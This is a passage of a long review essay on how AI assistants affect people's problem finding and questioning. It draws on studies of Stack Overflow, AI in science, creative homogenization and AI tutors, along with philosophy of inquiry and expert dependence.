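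The questions themselves are also useful. Beginners used to learn a subject partly by reading what others had asked, which showed them problems they hadn't known to look for. If a hundred people publicly ask why the same feature fails, its designers can see that the feature is at fault. When people ask an AI in private, only the AI company has a record of their questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that this will leave other developers with less material to train future models and give an advantage to whichever company already has the most users.

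Many of the experts who answered questions in public had also started by asking them there. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University of seven sites in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half after ChatGPT's release, while there was little change among committed regulars. This seems to conflict with Ching's finding that experts were leaving faster. The studies cover different sites and measure participation differently, so both could be right, but it isn't yet clear which group a forum loses first.

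### Scientists and the problems AI suits

AI handles the subjects with the most data well, which is why people left them on Stack Overflow and why scientists who use AI seem to cluster around them. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

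They trained BERT, a language model, to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. They first trained it on papers from eight AI journals and conferences, then used the model to find more such publications and trained it again on those. Experts then labeled a sample of papers without seeing the model's decisions. Measured against their labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875 out of a maximum of 1, where both missed papers and false alarms lower the score. It identified 310,957 papers as using AI, or 0.75% of the total.

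Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first research project, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't.

These differences probably overstate the benefit of AI. Well-funded or ambitious scientists may be more likely to adopt it, and scientists who publish more have more chances to be counted as AI users. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, 26% of scientists with 30 papers would have at least one AI paper, compared with 3% of those with three. AI users would then look much more productive even if AI did nothing for them. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage among scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

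To measure breadth, the researchers used a program that converts each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects end up close together. They drew batches of papers and measured how wide an area each batch covered. The typical batch of AI papers covered 4.63% less than that of other papers. The AI papers covered less in all six fields and in more than 70% of the over two hundred subfields.

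The abstract says that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study, which is a stronger claim than the comparison supports. AI papers are less than 1% of the total, and adding them to the rest doesn't narrow science as a whole unless the scientists who wrote them would otherwise have studied more unusual topics. Papers that share any method may also look somewhat alike because their abstracts use the same words, so it would be useful to know whether papers that use electron microscopes, for instance, are as tightly clustered.

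A second result is harder to explain by shared vocabulary. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues take this to mean that scientists are crowding around popular results without building on each other's work, and that they sometimes duplicate it.

### An instrument or an answer

Most of this research has little to do with asking a chatbot for answers. Hao and colleagues counted as AI such methods as principal component analysis, a long-established way of summarizing data, and neural networks that classify images. A biologist who uses such a network to count cells has usually chosen the question herself. A scientist who asks a chatbot what to study next may not mention it in the abstract, so this method could miss her use of AI. The results for papers since 2023, when chatbots became common, are consistent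 with the earlier ones, but the researchers call them preliminary.

The study is more useful as evidence about how a tool affects which problems people choose. Hao and colleagues examined why scientists use AI more for some topics than others. They found that a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding were almost unrelated to AI use, but the amount of available data appeared to matter a good deal. Questions about how natural phenomena originated often have little data, so they may get less attention. This would be another case of the displacement that Monosov's framework allows, in which a question that is easier to pursue takes the place of another.

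However, the same pattern would appear even if no scientist had changed what they study. If geneticists with large databases adopted AI and archaeologists with little data did not, AI papers would concentrate where data was plentiful. Following individual scientists would show whether their topics shift toward data-rich areas after they start using AI, more than the topics of similar colleagues who don't use it.

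*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favorable, linking AI use to more novel papers and more citations. It finds that much depends on how researchers use AI, and that what they study is highly novel when they adapt AI to their own field. Hao and colleagues could also be right, because a hundred papers may each depart from earlier work and still resemble one another.

### Better stories that were more alike

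Most researchers cite Doshi and Hauser's 2024 experiment with short stories as early evidence that using AI reduces variety. Some writers could use plot ideas from an AI and others worked without them. As *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) summarizes the results, the AI's ideas made stories more novel and useful on average, particularly those of the least creative writers. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more alike, because writers stayed close to the AI's suggestions and so fixated on much the same ideas.

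*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) calls this a social dilemma. A writer has good reason to accept the AI's help, even if doing so makes the stories as a whole less varied. The review describes a similar result from Riedl and Bogert's study of 52,000 chess players. Feedback from AI analysis tools improved individual play, but players increasingly chose the same openings.

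Most later experiments have also found that variety falls, but not all have found that individuals gain. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that people using ChatGPT produced ideas that were less distinct than those of people using another creativity tool. Boussioux and colleagues studied a crowdsourcing contest in which people working without AI proposed more novel solutions than people working with it, although the AI-assisted solutions scored higher on feasibility and value. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) also cites a finding by Moon, Green and Kushlev that essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. That comparison shows how uniform GPT-4's own essays were, and people who edit its suggestions may lose less variety.

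The loss may be avoidable. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having an AI write 300 plots in ten different personas. The results suggest that stories converge when everyone uses an AI set up the same way, and that more varied suggestions can preserve variety. In the elevator example, if the assistant's advice to each owner were still right 20% of the time but independent of its advice to the others, the chance that at least one owner was right would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, compared with 65% without the assistant.

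Real suggestions from one model are rarely that independent. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) also notes that existing experiments cover only a few combinations of AI, task and users, which makes it hard to predict how much a new tool will reduce variety.

### Scoring groups as well as people

Even well-run experiments on individuals can miss these losses. Shin and colleagues had judges rate designers' frames one at a time, so their results don't show whether AI users' frames were more alike. That would matter to a company that wanted several approaches to its lunch problem. The researchers could check by comparing the frames within each of their four groups. Stories and chess openings are only a rough guide, since neither involves deciding what a problem is about.

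A shrinking forum can also leave programmers who never use AI with fewer of other people's questions to read, and so fewer chances to come across a problem they hadn't thought of. Randomly giving AI to half the programmers in a study would not reveal this, because both halves would use the same shrunken forum. Researchers would have to randomize whole communities, for example by introducing AI answers on some forums before others, and then count how many different questions people asked and how many newcomers stayed.

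## Whether it matters who asks the questions

The losses described so far are of useful things, such as persistence or a variety of ways to frame a problem. If an AI found better problems than people do and caused none of these losses, some philosophers would still see a reason for people to ask their own questions, while others would see nothing wrong with letting the AI ask them.

### Three parts of epistemic agency

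Epistemic agency consists of choosing what to inquire into, conducting the inquiry and judging the result. Writers on AI often have only some of these in mind. *AI as Part of Self* (2026), for example, describes people as transferring epistemic agency when they let a chatbot decide which sources deserve trust. Someone who does this gives up some control over how she inquires and what she believes, but she may still have chosen the question.

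In *Zetetic Epistemology* ("zetetic" means having to do with inquiry), Jane Friedman (2020) describes an inquiry that shows where each kind of control applies. On a walk along the waterfront, she wonders why so many boats have names beginning with "S.S.", but she is busy and drops the question. A week later she wins a boat, looks up the abbreviation, and learns that it stands for "steam screw", a kind of steamship. Her boat is a canoe, so she leaves "S.S." out of its name. She opened the question on her walk, began to investigate it when she had a boat to name, and settled it when she came to believe an answer. Choosing what to inquire into includes both opening a question and deciding to investigate it, because people are curious about far more than they have time to look into.

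A person can keep control over what she believes but lose control over what she inquires into. Suppose the building owner's assistant sends her one question every Monday, such as whether to replace the elevator's motor, with the evidence on both sides. She checks the sources and rejects any conclusion the evidence doesn't support. After a year she has about fifty well-founded beliefs, but she has never wondered about anything the assistant didn't raise, such as whether the tenants are bored. A person can also choose the question and leave the answer to someone else, as when a patient decides to find out whether she can safely run a marathon and leaves the tests and the verdict to a cardiologist.

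*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* points out that an AI's response may prompt a student to reframe a problem or ask a new question, but she is still in charge if she decides whether to pursue it. The sense of agency that Shin's designers reported doesn't establish who did the framing, because people can feel in control when they aren't.

### Relying on experts

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is the classic defense of relying on others. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity is correct, though he hasn't examined the evidence for the first and couldn't follow the mathematics of the second. He argues that such beliefs are rational because a layperson can have good reasons to believe something if she has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. Her reasons are evidence that the expert has done the necessary inquiry,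 not evidence for the claim itself.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment that 99 authors published in 1983. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The physicists then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they wanted. Nobody could have done this alone, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community knows it. He calls thinking for oneself about everything a "romantic ideal" and argues that it would leave people with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

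If Hardwig is right, relying on an AI is no worse in principle than relying on a physicist. But the user needs good reasons to think the AI's answer is based on adequate inquiry, and the SUV buyers who accepted GPT-3.5's wrong figures had few such reasons. Hardwig also says a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome. That exception could cover an assistant whose maker sells advertising to elevator companies.

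The bigger limitation is that Hardwig's argument is about what to believe. It supports letting somebody else investigate and reach a verdict, as the marathon runner does. The argument could be extended to which questions to ask, since a cardiologist also knows better than the patient what to ask about her heart. This seems right for questions that serve an aim the patient already has. It is less convincing for the aim itself, because a cardiologist has no special knowledge of how much the marathon means to the patient.

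Deference may also suit laypeople better than experts. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that thinking for oneself remains an appropriate ideal for experts. One reason to agree is that a consensus gives outsiders better evidence when its members have judged separately. Suppose three experts each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and yes and no are equally likely to be the right answer. If they judge independently and all agree, they are right about 98% of the time (0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³)). If all three repeat an AI that is right 80% of the time, their shared answer is still right only 80% of the time.

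### Minds that include machines

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that objects outside the head, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's mind. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarizes their conditions, the object must be reliably available and easy to access, and its owner must automatically endorse its contents.

Clark has since applied this view to generative AI. According to a critical column in UnHerd, he thinks that what looks like mental decline may be "careful husbanding of our own on-board cognitive capital". On this view, a person who no longer frames problems in her head has lost little if she and her AI together still frame them well. Clark qualifies this, *Doom Researching* (2026) reports, by recommending "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning practices that make outsourced thinking contribute to a person's own thinking instead of degrading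 it. *Doom Researching* contrasts using AI to look up a reference, which leaves the researcher's judgment intact, with "disruptive offloading", in which the AI determines what questions matter.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* objects that automatic endorsement is the main way teams of people and AI fail. Someone who uses a chatbot well checks its answers, so by the original conditions she is consulting it, and it isn't part of her mind. Clark doesn't count every useful resource as an extension. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a chatbot that answers questions by retrieving passages from 58 of Clark's publications. They concluded that it did not qualify as an extended system, even though it depended on that library. Their conclusion was about the chatbot and its library, so it leaves open whether a chatbot can extend its user's mind.

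Whether the assistant counts as part of its user's mind matters much less than it might seem. Even if it does, its maker can change it overnight, and it is also part of many other people's minds. Counting it as part of her mind therefore doesn't tell the user how much control she has over which questions she asks, and she will want to know that if she cares about choosing her own.

### The time people save

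An economist might argue that faster answers should lead people to ask more questions. Suppose the owner has ten hours a week to think about her building, and each question takes her one hour to find and four to answer. She deals with two questions a week and spends two hours finding them. If an assistant cuts the answering time to 15 minutes per question, she can deal with eight questions and spend eight hours finding them, which gives her four times as much practice at finding problems.

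This is a good argument, but it assumes that she uses the saved hours to work on her building and keeps looking for questions as carefully as before. She could instead go home early or take the first eight questions that occur to her. The evidence is mixed. Questions that combined topics in new ways became more common on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, while people in Liu's experiments gave up more readily after AI help. The argument also assumes that the assistant can't find questions as easily as it answers them.

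### Inquisitiveness as a virtue

The philosopher Lani Watson (2018), in *Educating for Good Questioning*, defines a good questioner as someone who "acts competently in order to elicit worthwhile information". A questioner can fail at either part. Asking a detective at a crime scene what she had for lunch elicits nothing worthwhile, and asking her three-year-old daughter about fingerprints is incompetent.

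Watson distinguishes the skill of good questioning from the virtue of inquisitiveness, which also requires wanting to ask good questions and actually asking them. Unlike a pianist's skill, which remains when she stops playing, honesty is lost when a person stops telling the truth. Someone who lets an AI do all her asking could therefore keep the skill but lose the virtue. Letting AI take over the asking would then be a loss in itself, even if she did as well as ever on every test without AI.

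An obvious reply is that virtues matter for what they produce. If the assistant asks better questions than the owner would, her tenants have little reason to care about her character. Watson, too, argues only that schools should teach good questioning insofar as intellectual character is worth cultivating. A defender of inquisitiveness could answer that people value an inquisitive life for its own sake, just as they enjoy playing the piano even when better recordings exist. That gives people who like asking questions a good reason to continue, but it is a weaker reason to worry about the owner, who may prefer to be curious about her garden.

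Watson and Hardwig disagree less than they seem to. Watson adopts an account of intellectual autonomy that includes a "wise dependence" on other people's knowledge, and she counts deciding whom to ask as part of the skill. Using an AI could even give people practice in forming questions. In her classroom example, a teacher helps a student stuck on an equation by having him work out exactly what he needs to ask, instead of giving him the solution. Someone who writes a careful prompt does similar work. But a capable assistant often guesses what a vague question means and answers it well, so the user has less reason to ask a better one.

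In *Cultivating Curiosity in the Information Age* (2022), Watson argues that everyone who relies on technology should learn to question well, because vicious forms of curiosity can otherwise emerge. The philosopher Marcelo Cabral extends her account to groups. He treats social inquisitiveness as a virtue of communities and judges it by the quality of the relations within them. On his account, a forum like Stack Overflow could lose this virtue even if each of its former members stayed just as curious.

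### Whether failing to ask is a mistake

Philosophers who study knowledge have mostly asked when people should believe something. By that standard, the owner who carefully evaluates her Monday questions does nothing wrong. Friedman proposes adding norms for the whole inquiry, from the first curiosity to the final belief. Philosophers could then also ask whether the owner should have wondered about something else.

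Friedman argues that people shouldn't keep a question open while believing a complete answer to it. So if the owner believes that a new motor is the complete answer to how to make the elevator faster, she is right to stop wondering about that. Her mistake, if she has made one, is that she never opened the question of what bothers her tenants. Friedman says less about when a person ought to open a question. She does list considerations for choosing which open questions to investigate, such as how curious the person is, how valuable an answer would be and how hard it would be to get.

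Falbo (2023) argues in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* that this expansion goes too far. She adapts a case from Friedman's *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* about Darius, a window washer who needs to count the windows of the CN Tower in Toronto. He keeps noticing other things, such as a child's light-up shoes, and loses count. Each belief he forms is rational, but he is a terrible inquirer. Falbo regards his failing as practical, because he isn't doing what his goal requires. She notes that hunger also makes people worse at inquiry, but that doesn't give them an epistemic reason to eat.

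If Falbo is right, the owner's neglect of her tenants is a failing because of her goals and her duties to them, just as forgetting to have the elevator serviced would be. On this view, an owner who serves those goals and duties better by letting an AI ask the questions makes no mistake.

### Questions that a tool leaves out

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Messeri and the psychologist Crockett raise a problem that careful individuals may be unable to prevent. They reviewed scientists' proposals for AI and found four imagined roles: an Oracle that digests the literature and generates hypotheses, a Surrogate that replaces human participants or other sources of data, a Quant that analyzes data, and an Arbiter that judges papers.

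They agree with Hardwig that people have to rely on one another's knowledge, but they warn that people mistake others' understanding for their own. In one experiment they cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, even though they had learned nothing about how it worked.

Messeri and Crockett's most relevant claim is that scientists who rely on AI may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can help test. They call this the illusion of exploratory breadth. Suppose a laboratory used to test ten hypotheses a year, five of them through long interviews. With AI it tests forty, two of them through interviews. Because its total output has quadrupled, few people are likely to notice that its interview research has shrunk by more than half. Messeri and Crockett give a real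 precedent from before AI. When online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires about people's own behavior became more common relative to direct observation, because they are easier to run online.

Hao and colleagues measured a narrowing of topics that fits this account, but their result doesn't show that scientists are unaware of the narrowing. Messeri and Crockett make an argument about the illusion but don't measure it. Researchers could ask scientists how much of their field AI can address and compare their estimates with the field's actual range of questions.

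A defender of AI could also reply that the blind spot will shrink. Language models can analyze both interviews and numbers, and an Oracle that reads everything might find questions that specialists have neglected. Messeri and Crockett expect the risk to persist as AI improves, because people will trust more convincing systems more readily. They also argue that the questions scientists ask depend partly on their experiences and social position. For instance, scientists' topics correlate with their race and gender, so a diverse group covers more subjects. An AI that seems neutral may reflect its training data and its developers' outlook, and reading more of the same literature wouldn't necessarily correct this.

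### People ask and AI answers

A division of labor in which people ask the questions and AI answers them is stable only if AI remains worse at finding questions, or if its time is scarce. Many people hope for this arrangement, and it would suit the owner who now spends eight of her ten hours finding questions. Under economists' principle of comparative advantage, people should specialize in what they are relatively best at, even if a partner is better at everything. But this depends on the partner having limited time. If the owner can cheaply run a second copy of her assistant, one copy can find questions while the other answers them.

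AI systems already propose problems. Messeri and Crockett cite work on using AI to generate hypotheses about proteins and materials. Enthusiasts had predicted that AI would also reveal hidden connections between findings, but Messeri and Crockett noted in 2024 that it had not yet done so. A current assistant will list hypotheses or research questions on almost any subject within seconds. The quality of these suggestions is harder to judge than AI's ability to solve problems.

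When an AI proves a conjecture that mathematicians posed decades ago, it solves what Getzels called a presented problem, one that people had already found and judged to be worth years of work. The proof is still some evidence about the AI's ability to find problems, because a long proof usually requires choosing smaller problems along the way. The clear test of those smaller problems is whether they help with the proof. A new research question has no such test, and its value may become clear only after people have worked on it for years.

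Proposing many problems is also easier than choosing among them. Suppose 2% of an AI's hypotheses are worth testing, compared with 10% of a scientist's. If the AI produces 1,000 and the scientist produces 20, the AI has 20 good ones and the scientist has two. But someone has to find the AI's 20 good ones among 980 others, and if each test takes a month in a laboratory, the scientist's short list is the better place to start. An AI that could rank its hypotheses reliably would remove the scientist's advantage.

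A fair comparison would have people and AI systems each submit the few problems they rank as most promising. Experts would rate the problems without knowing the source, and researchers would check years later which had led to useful results. The submissions should include problems that nobody had asked about, because an AI that receives a topic and a request for hypotheses has been given part of the problem.

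### If AI finds problems well

Even if AI passes such a test, people would still have to set aims, because whether a problem is worth working on depends on what somebody wants. The UnHerd column asks how people who have lost their critical faculties could tell which goals and problems to pursue, and calls it a "comforting fantasy" that machines might settle our ultimate aims. But setting aims may take little skill at finding problems. The owner can tell her assistant that she wants contented tenants and low costs, and let it find whatever stands in the way. She still sets the aims, though she may do almost no inquiring. Aims this vague also leave the assistant to make many decisions, such as how much discomfort is acceptable for a given saving.

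The problem also has to reflect what matters to the people it affects, and leaving the question to a human doesn't ensure that they have a say in it. Hardwig's reasons for deferring to experts support listening to the tenants, because they have the best evidence about what bothers them. An AI could interview all of them, and might do it more patiently than the owner. Daniel Friedman's *Zetetic rights and wrong(ing)s* defends a right to influence the course of an inquiry. If tenants have such a right, an owner who frames the problem without consulting them may wrong them more than an AI that consults them and acts on what it hears.

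Finally, someone has to notice when an AI frames a problem badly. This is the best remaining reason to preserve the skill, but its strength depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the owner alone would misframe 30 problems in 100, while the assistant misframes 5. She might catch three of those five if she is in practice but only one if she is out of practice. That would leave four misframed problems instead of two, which is still far fewer than 30. If she caught only one error in five, the assistant would have to misframe about 38 problems in 100 before she did better alone.

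The calculation treats every error as equally bad and considers only one owner. If thousands of owners share an assistant and are all out of practice, a bad framing could go unnoticed for years. To protect against this, enough people in enough different positions need to keep finding problems unaided, and the others need a way to hear from them.

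## How assistants could be designed to keep people asking

People can stay in practice at finding problems while using assistants, provided the assistants leave them some of the work. Developers can often change how an assistant responds with a paragraph of instructions, without needing a new model. Researchers have tried four main changes: asking for the user's own attempt first, giving hints instead of answers, asking questions back, and prompting the user to come up with questions or ways to frame a problem. Most of these researchers measured exam results, which are better evidence about learning than about asking questions.

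### One complaint and four replies

Suppose the building owner tells an assistant that her tenants keep complaining about the slow elevator and asks how to make it faster. An ordinary assistant lists eight ways. The table shows how assistants with four other designs might reply.

| Design | The assistant's reply | What the owner still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt first | Write down what you think is wrong and what you would try, and then I'll respond. | Commit to a frame and a solution |
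| Hint | How long a wait feels depends partly on what people do while they wait. | Work out what follows for her building |
| Question back | What exactly do the tenants say when they complain? | Go and find out |
| Prompt to ask | Write three questions for a tenant, and restate the complaint as a problem that isn't about speed. | Think of the questions and the new frame |

The hint nearly tells her that the tenants may be bored, which leaves her little of the reframing to do. The question back sends her to the tenants, which is probably the most useful thing she could do, but the assistant noticed the gap in her knowledge for her. Asking for an attempt makes her think before she sees anyone else's ideas, but it doesn't make her doubt her frame, and once she has written "a stronger motor" she may want to defend it. Only the last design has her produce the questions, and even then she doesn't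 have to notice for herself that there is something to ask.

### Asking for an attempt

People who write down their own ideas before seeing an assistant's suggestions can't fixate on those suggestions while they write, and they have something to compare them with afterward. In Zsoldos and Király's study, preschoolers explored more if they had found something for themselves before an adult taught them.

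The best evidence from adults concerns mathematics. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues gave 1,200 people practice problems online. Some had to attempt each problem before seeing the correct answer, and others saw the answer first. Some also received an explanation written by a language model. On a later test with new questions, people who had received explanations did better. The benefit was largest for those who had attempted the problems first, but explanations also helped those who saw them before making an attempt.

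Developers can easily build this rule into a product. Contractor and Reyes mention a math platform where Kim and colleagues made AI tutoring available only after a student had attempted the problem. Deciding what counts as an attempt is harder. A student can unlock the help by typing a random number, and the owner can do so by typing "motor?".

To test this for framing, researchers could repeat Shin's comparison with an added group of designers who write two frames of their own before seeing any from the AI. If this made them fixate less on the AI's frames, they should produce more varied ones, but they might instead fixate on their own first ideas.

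### Hints in place of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of an ordinary assistant with one with guardrails. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practiced mathematics and then took an exam without AI. One group practiced with "GPT Base", which was GPT-4 behind an ordinary chat interface. Another used "GPT Tutor", the same model instructed to guide students with hints based partly on material from teachers. A control group had only textbooks and notes. The table gives the two AI groups' results relative to the control group, using Knowledge at Wharton's description of the tutor group's exam result.

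| Group | Grades during practice | Grades on the exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

A student who would have scored 60 on the exam after practicing with a textbook would therefore score about 50 after practicing with GPT Base. The guarded tutor largely prevented this loss but did not produce a gain. Students whose practice grades had more than doubled did no better on the exam than students who had worked from their notes, so practice grades were a very poor guide to learning. Students also overestimated how much they had learned.

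The hints may not be the only reason students did better with the tutor than with the plain chatbot. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, the plain chatbot solved only about half of the problems correctly, whereas the researchers had given the tutor correct solutions. The tools therefore differed in accuracy as well as in how much they gave away, and some students may have learned wrong methods from the plain chatbot. KQED also reports that students using the plain chatbot often just asked for the answer, which greater accuracy would not have prevented. Current models rarely fail at high school mathematics, so repeating the experiment with them would better isolate the effect of hints.

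A more recent trial found that a guarded assistant can help students as well as avoid harming them. In *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (2026), Andy Tao Li, De Liu and Teng Ye studied 583 students in 12 analytics courses at Chinese universities. According to *The Answer Machine*, a blog review of the paper, they randomly assigned students to practice with a search engine, standard ChatGPT or a "guided discovery" version. The guided version was the same model with about 200 words of instructions to break problems down and supply background knowledge but never give the final answer.

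Students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.1 points higher than the search engine group during practice but 4.2 points lower on a paper exam. Students with the guided version scored 9.2 points higher than the search engine group on the exam and still had an advantage weeks later. They also asked follow-up questions at a 56.5% higher rate than students with standard ChatGPT. This is a rare case of a design that made people both learn and ask more, although students who can't get the answer have to keep asking to finish.

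The guided students spent about half a minute longer on each problem, and the extra time seems to have helped. For them, each additional minute of practice was associated with 4.3 more points on the exam, while time made no detectable difference with standard ChatGPT. Students chose how long to practice, but diligence alone seems unlikely to explain the link, because it would presumably have produced one with standard ChatGPT too.

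These results are more favorable to hints than those of Kumar, Jordan and colleagues or Wu's group. This may be because students with guided ChatGPT, like the hint users in Liu's experiments, could say where they were stuck and get help with that step.

How well hints work also depends on what students already know. For each step up the researchers' scale of familiarity with the course, students gained 6.6 points more from the guided version. A beginner who can't interpret a hint may just be confused, and would be better off with a worked example.

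Some students don't need a guardrail. Undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's study learned more with plain ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes classed 61% of the AI users as working with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and another 27% as also having it do some of the work for them. Withholding answers is likely to help most when students just want to get an assignment done.

All of these exams tested students on problems a teacher had set, so even a large gain doesn't show whether a student would notice a strange number in a table nobody had asked her to check.

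### Asking questions back

*Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) came closer to testing this, in an experiment with an assistant that questioned students. Gousopoulos had 270 secondary school students work out how a community should respond to climate change. Ninety of them used an AI assistant that asked for evidence, raised the views of people they had overlooked and refused to make the decision for them. Another 90 did the same inquiry with printed questions, which Gousopoulos matched as closely as he could to the assistant's. The other 90 learned the same content from a teacher without investigating the decision themselves.

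Students filled in worksheets on seven steps of decision-making before and after the lessons, and coders rated each step from 1 to 4. The table shows the average gains on three of the steps and in total.

| | Questioning AI | Printed questions | Teacher-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem and its causes | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Considering the people affected | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Planning how to monitor the results | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
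| Total for all seven steps | 5.99 | 4.63 | 2.59 |

Overall, the students with AI gained 0.69 standard deviations more than those with printed questions. Their advantage was only 0.15 in defining the problem, the step closest to framing. With 90 students in each group, the 95% interval for that figure is about −0.14 to 0.44, so the assistant may have added nothing there. A printed question can prompt students to define the problem as well as a chatbot can. The chatbot's advantage was largest in planning, where a good question depends on what the student has already proposed.

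The true uncertainty is greater than this because Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to each condition, so a good teacher or a lively class could have produced part of the difference. Surprisingly, no student's rating dropped on any step across 1,890 pairs of ratings, even though about three-fifths of the ratings started above the lowest level and so could have dropped. Coders who score written answers twice usually mark a few lower the second time by chance alone.

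Gousopoulos concludes that AI helps most when it asks questions rather than giving answers. His students' results are compatible with that, but no group in his experiment used an assistant that gave answers, so he couldn't compare the two.

Ordinary assistants already ask questions, but seldom ones that invite the user to consider causes, assumptions, other viewpoints or missing information. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted assistants' questions in four public collections of conversations and found that between 17% and 28% were of this kind. Most served the task, such as asking which format the user wanted, or kept the conversation going, such as offering to continue. The conversations involve older models such as GPT-4, and in one collection human volunteers wrote the assistant's side, so current assistants may ask such questions more or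 less often.

Borah and colleagues also examined what users wrote next, comparing conversations on similar topics with the same family of model. After a question meant to provoke thought, users were slightly more likely to ask something themselves in one collection and slightly less likely in two others. A language model did rate their replies as more curious, by roughly 10 to 14 percentage points in the three collections of real conversations. But a user who has just been asked "why?" will naturally write about reasons, which can look like curiosity. The ratings also conflict with a separate analysis that followed users over five messages, where the difference was negative for the first three. So it isn't clear that a curious assistant makes its users more curious.

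An assistant that asks questions might even make people less likely to ask their own. If it always asks the owner what her tenants say, she will learn to wait for that question. Her answers will be good and her buildings will improve, but she will do no more problem finding than when her assistant sent her a question every Monday. To serve as scaffolding, the assistant would have to ask less as she asks more, and none of these studies tested one that did.

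### Getting the user to ask

Before they studied the French pupils using ChatGPT, Abdelghani and colleagues built software agents that train younger children to ask curious questions. A child reads a short text, and the agent offers cues, such as a question word and a related idea, which the child has to turn into a question that the text doesn't answer. In a 2022 experiment with 51 primary school pupils, those whose agent gave such cues asked more and better questions, explored for longer and learned more than those with a neutral agent.

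Writing the cues by hand is slow, so in a 2023 study with 75 children aged nine and ten, the researchers had GPT-3 write them. Children did about as well with GPT-3's cues as with handwritten ones when both led to a predetermined question. They did better with open cues, which could lead to several questions. This suggests that an agent should let the child choose the question where possible. However, the study compared kinds of cue, and the most important measure for problem finding would be how many questions children ask months later when reading a book without an agent.

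A chatbot can also be better than a search engine at helping people pose problems. Yahya, Rusijono and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Generative AI Support Inquiry-Based Learning?*, cite a study of 97 Chinese third graders by Dai and colleagues, in which a chatbot improved the children's ability to pose science problems.

For adults, the closest equivalent is a tool that prompts them to reframe a problem. Xu, Konnova and colleagues (2025), in *Productive vs. Reflective*, built one around the "Five Whys", an exercise in which people ask why a problem occurs, then why that cause occurs, and so on. If the owner began with tenants' complaints about a slow elevator, she might answer first that they hate the wait, and then that they have nothing to do in the lobby. After the last "why", she would restate the problem.

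The researchers randomly assigned students to three versions of the exercise and analyzed results from 47 students. Sixteen did the whole exercise themselves. For another 16, GPT-4 wrote each "why" question based on what the students had written, and the students wrote every "because" themselves. For the other 15, GPT-4 wrote both the questions and the answers, and the students reviewed them. All the students then wrote their own new problem statement.

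Students who answered GPT-4's questions covered 1.4 more topic categories in their statements than students without AI (95% interval 0.2 to 2.5), and those who read its completed exercise covered 1.5 more (0.3 to 2.7). So students who only got questions broadened the problem about as much as those who got the completed exercise. They were also more confident in their process. One student with the completed exercise said it was hard to restate the problem in her own way because GPT-4's version was already so clear.

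This is encouraging because it suggests that an assistant can broaden how people frame a problem without framing it for them. But a broader frame isn't necessarily a better one, and Xu and colleagues did not rate the quality of the statements or test what their students could do later without the tool. Shin's designers, whose AI also worked through a structured method, wrote frames that were no better than those of people without AI. The group without AI in Xu's study may also have had the most practice at asking "why" five times.

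### What classrooms have tried

Yahya and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of generative AI in inquiry-based learning, in which students pose questions, gather evidence and build explanations. The AI served as a source of information in 40 of the studies and generated questions in only seven.

| Phase | Used AI | Did not use AI | Didn't specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation: getting interested in a problem | 20 | 10 | 36 |
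| Conceptualization: forming questions or hypotheses | 27 | 5 | 34 |
| Investigation: gathering and analyzing evidence | 45 | 1 | 20 |
| Conclusion: building an explanation | 29 | 3 | 34 |
| Discussion: presenting and reflecting | 28 | 5 | 33 |

AI support was rarest in the opening phase, at 30.3% of studies. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because more than half of the articles didn't specify whether students used AI in that phase. Of the 30 that did specify, two-thirds reported using it. More AI in the opening phase also may not be an improvement, since a teacher who wants students to find their own problems might sensibly keep the assistant out until they have one.

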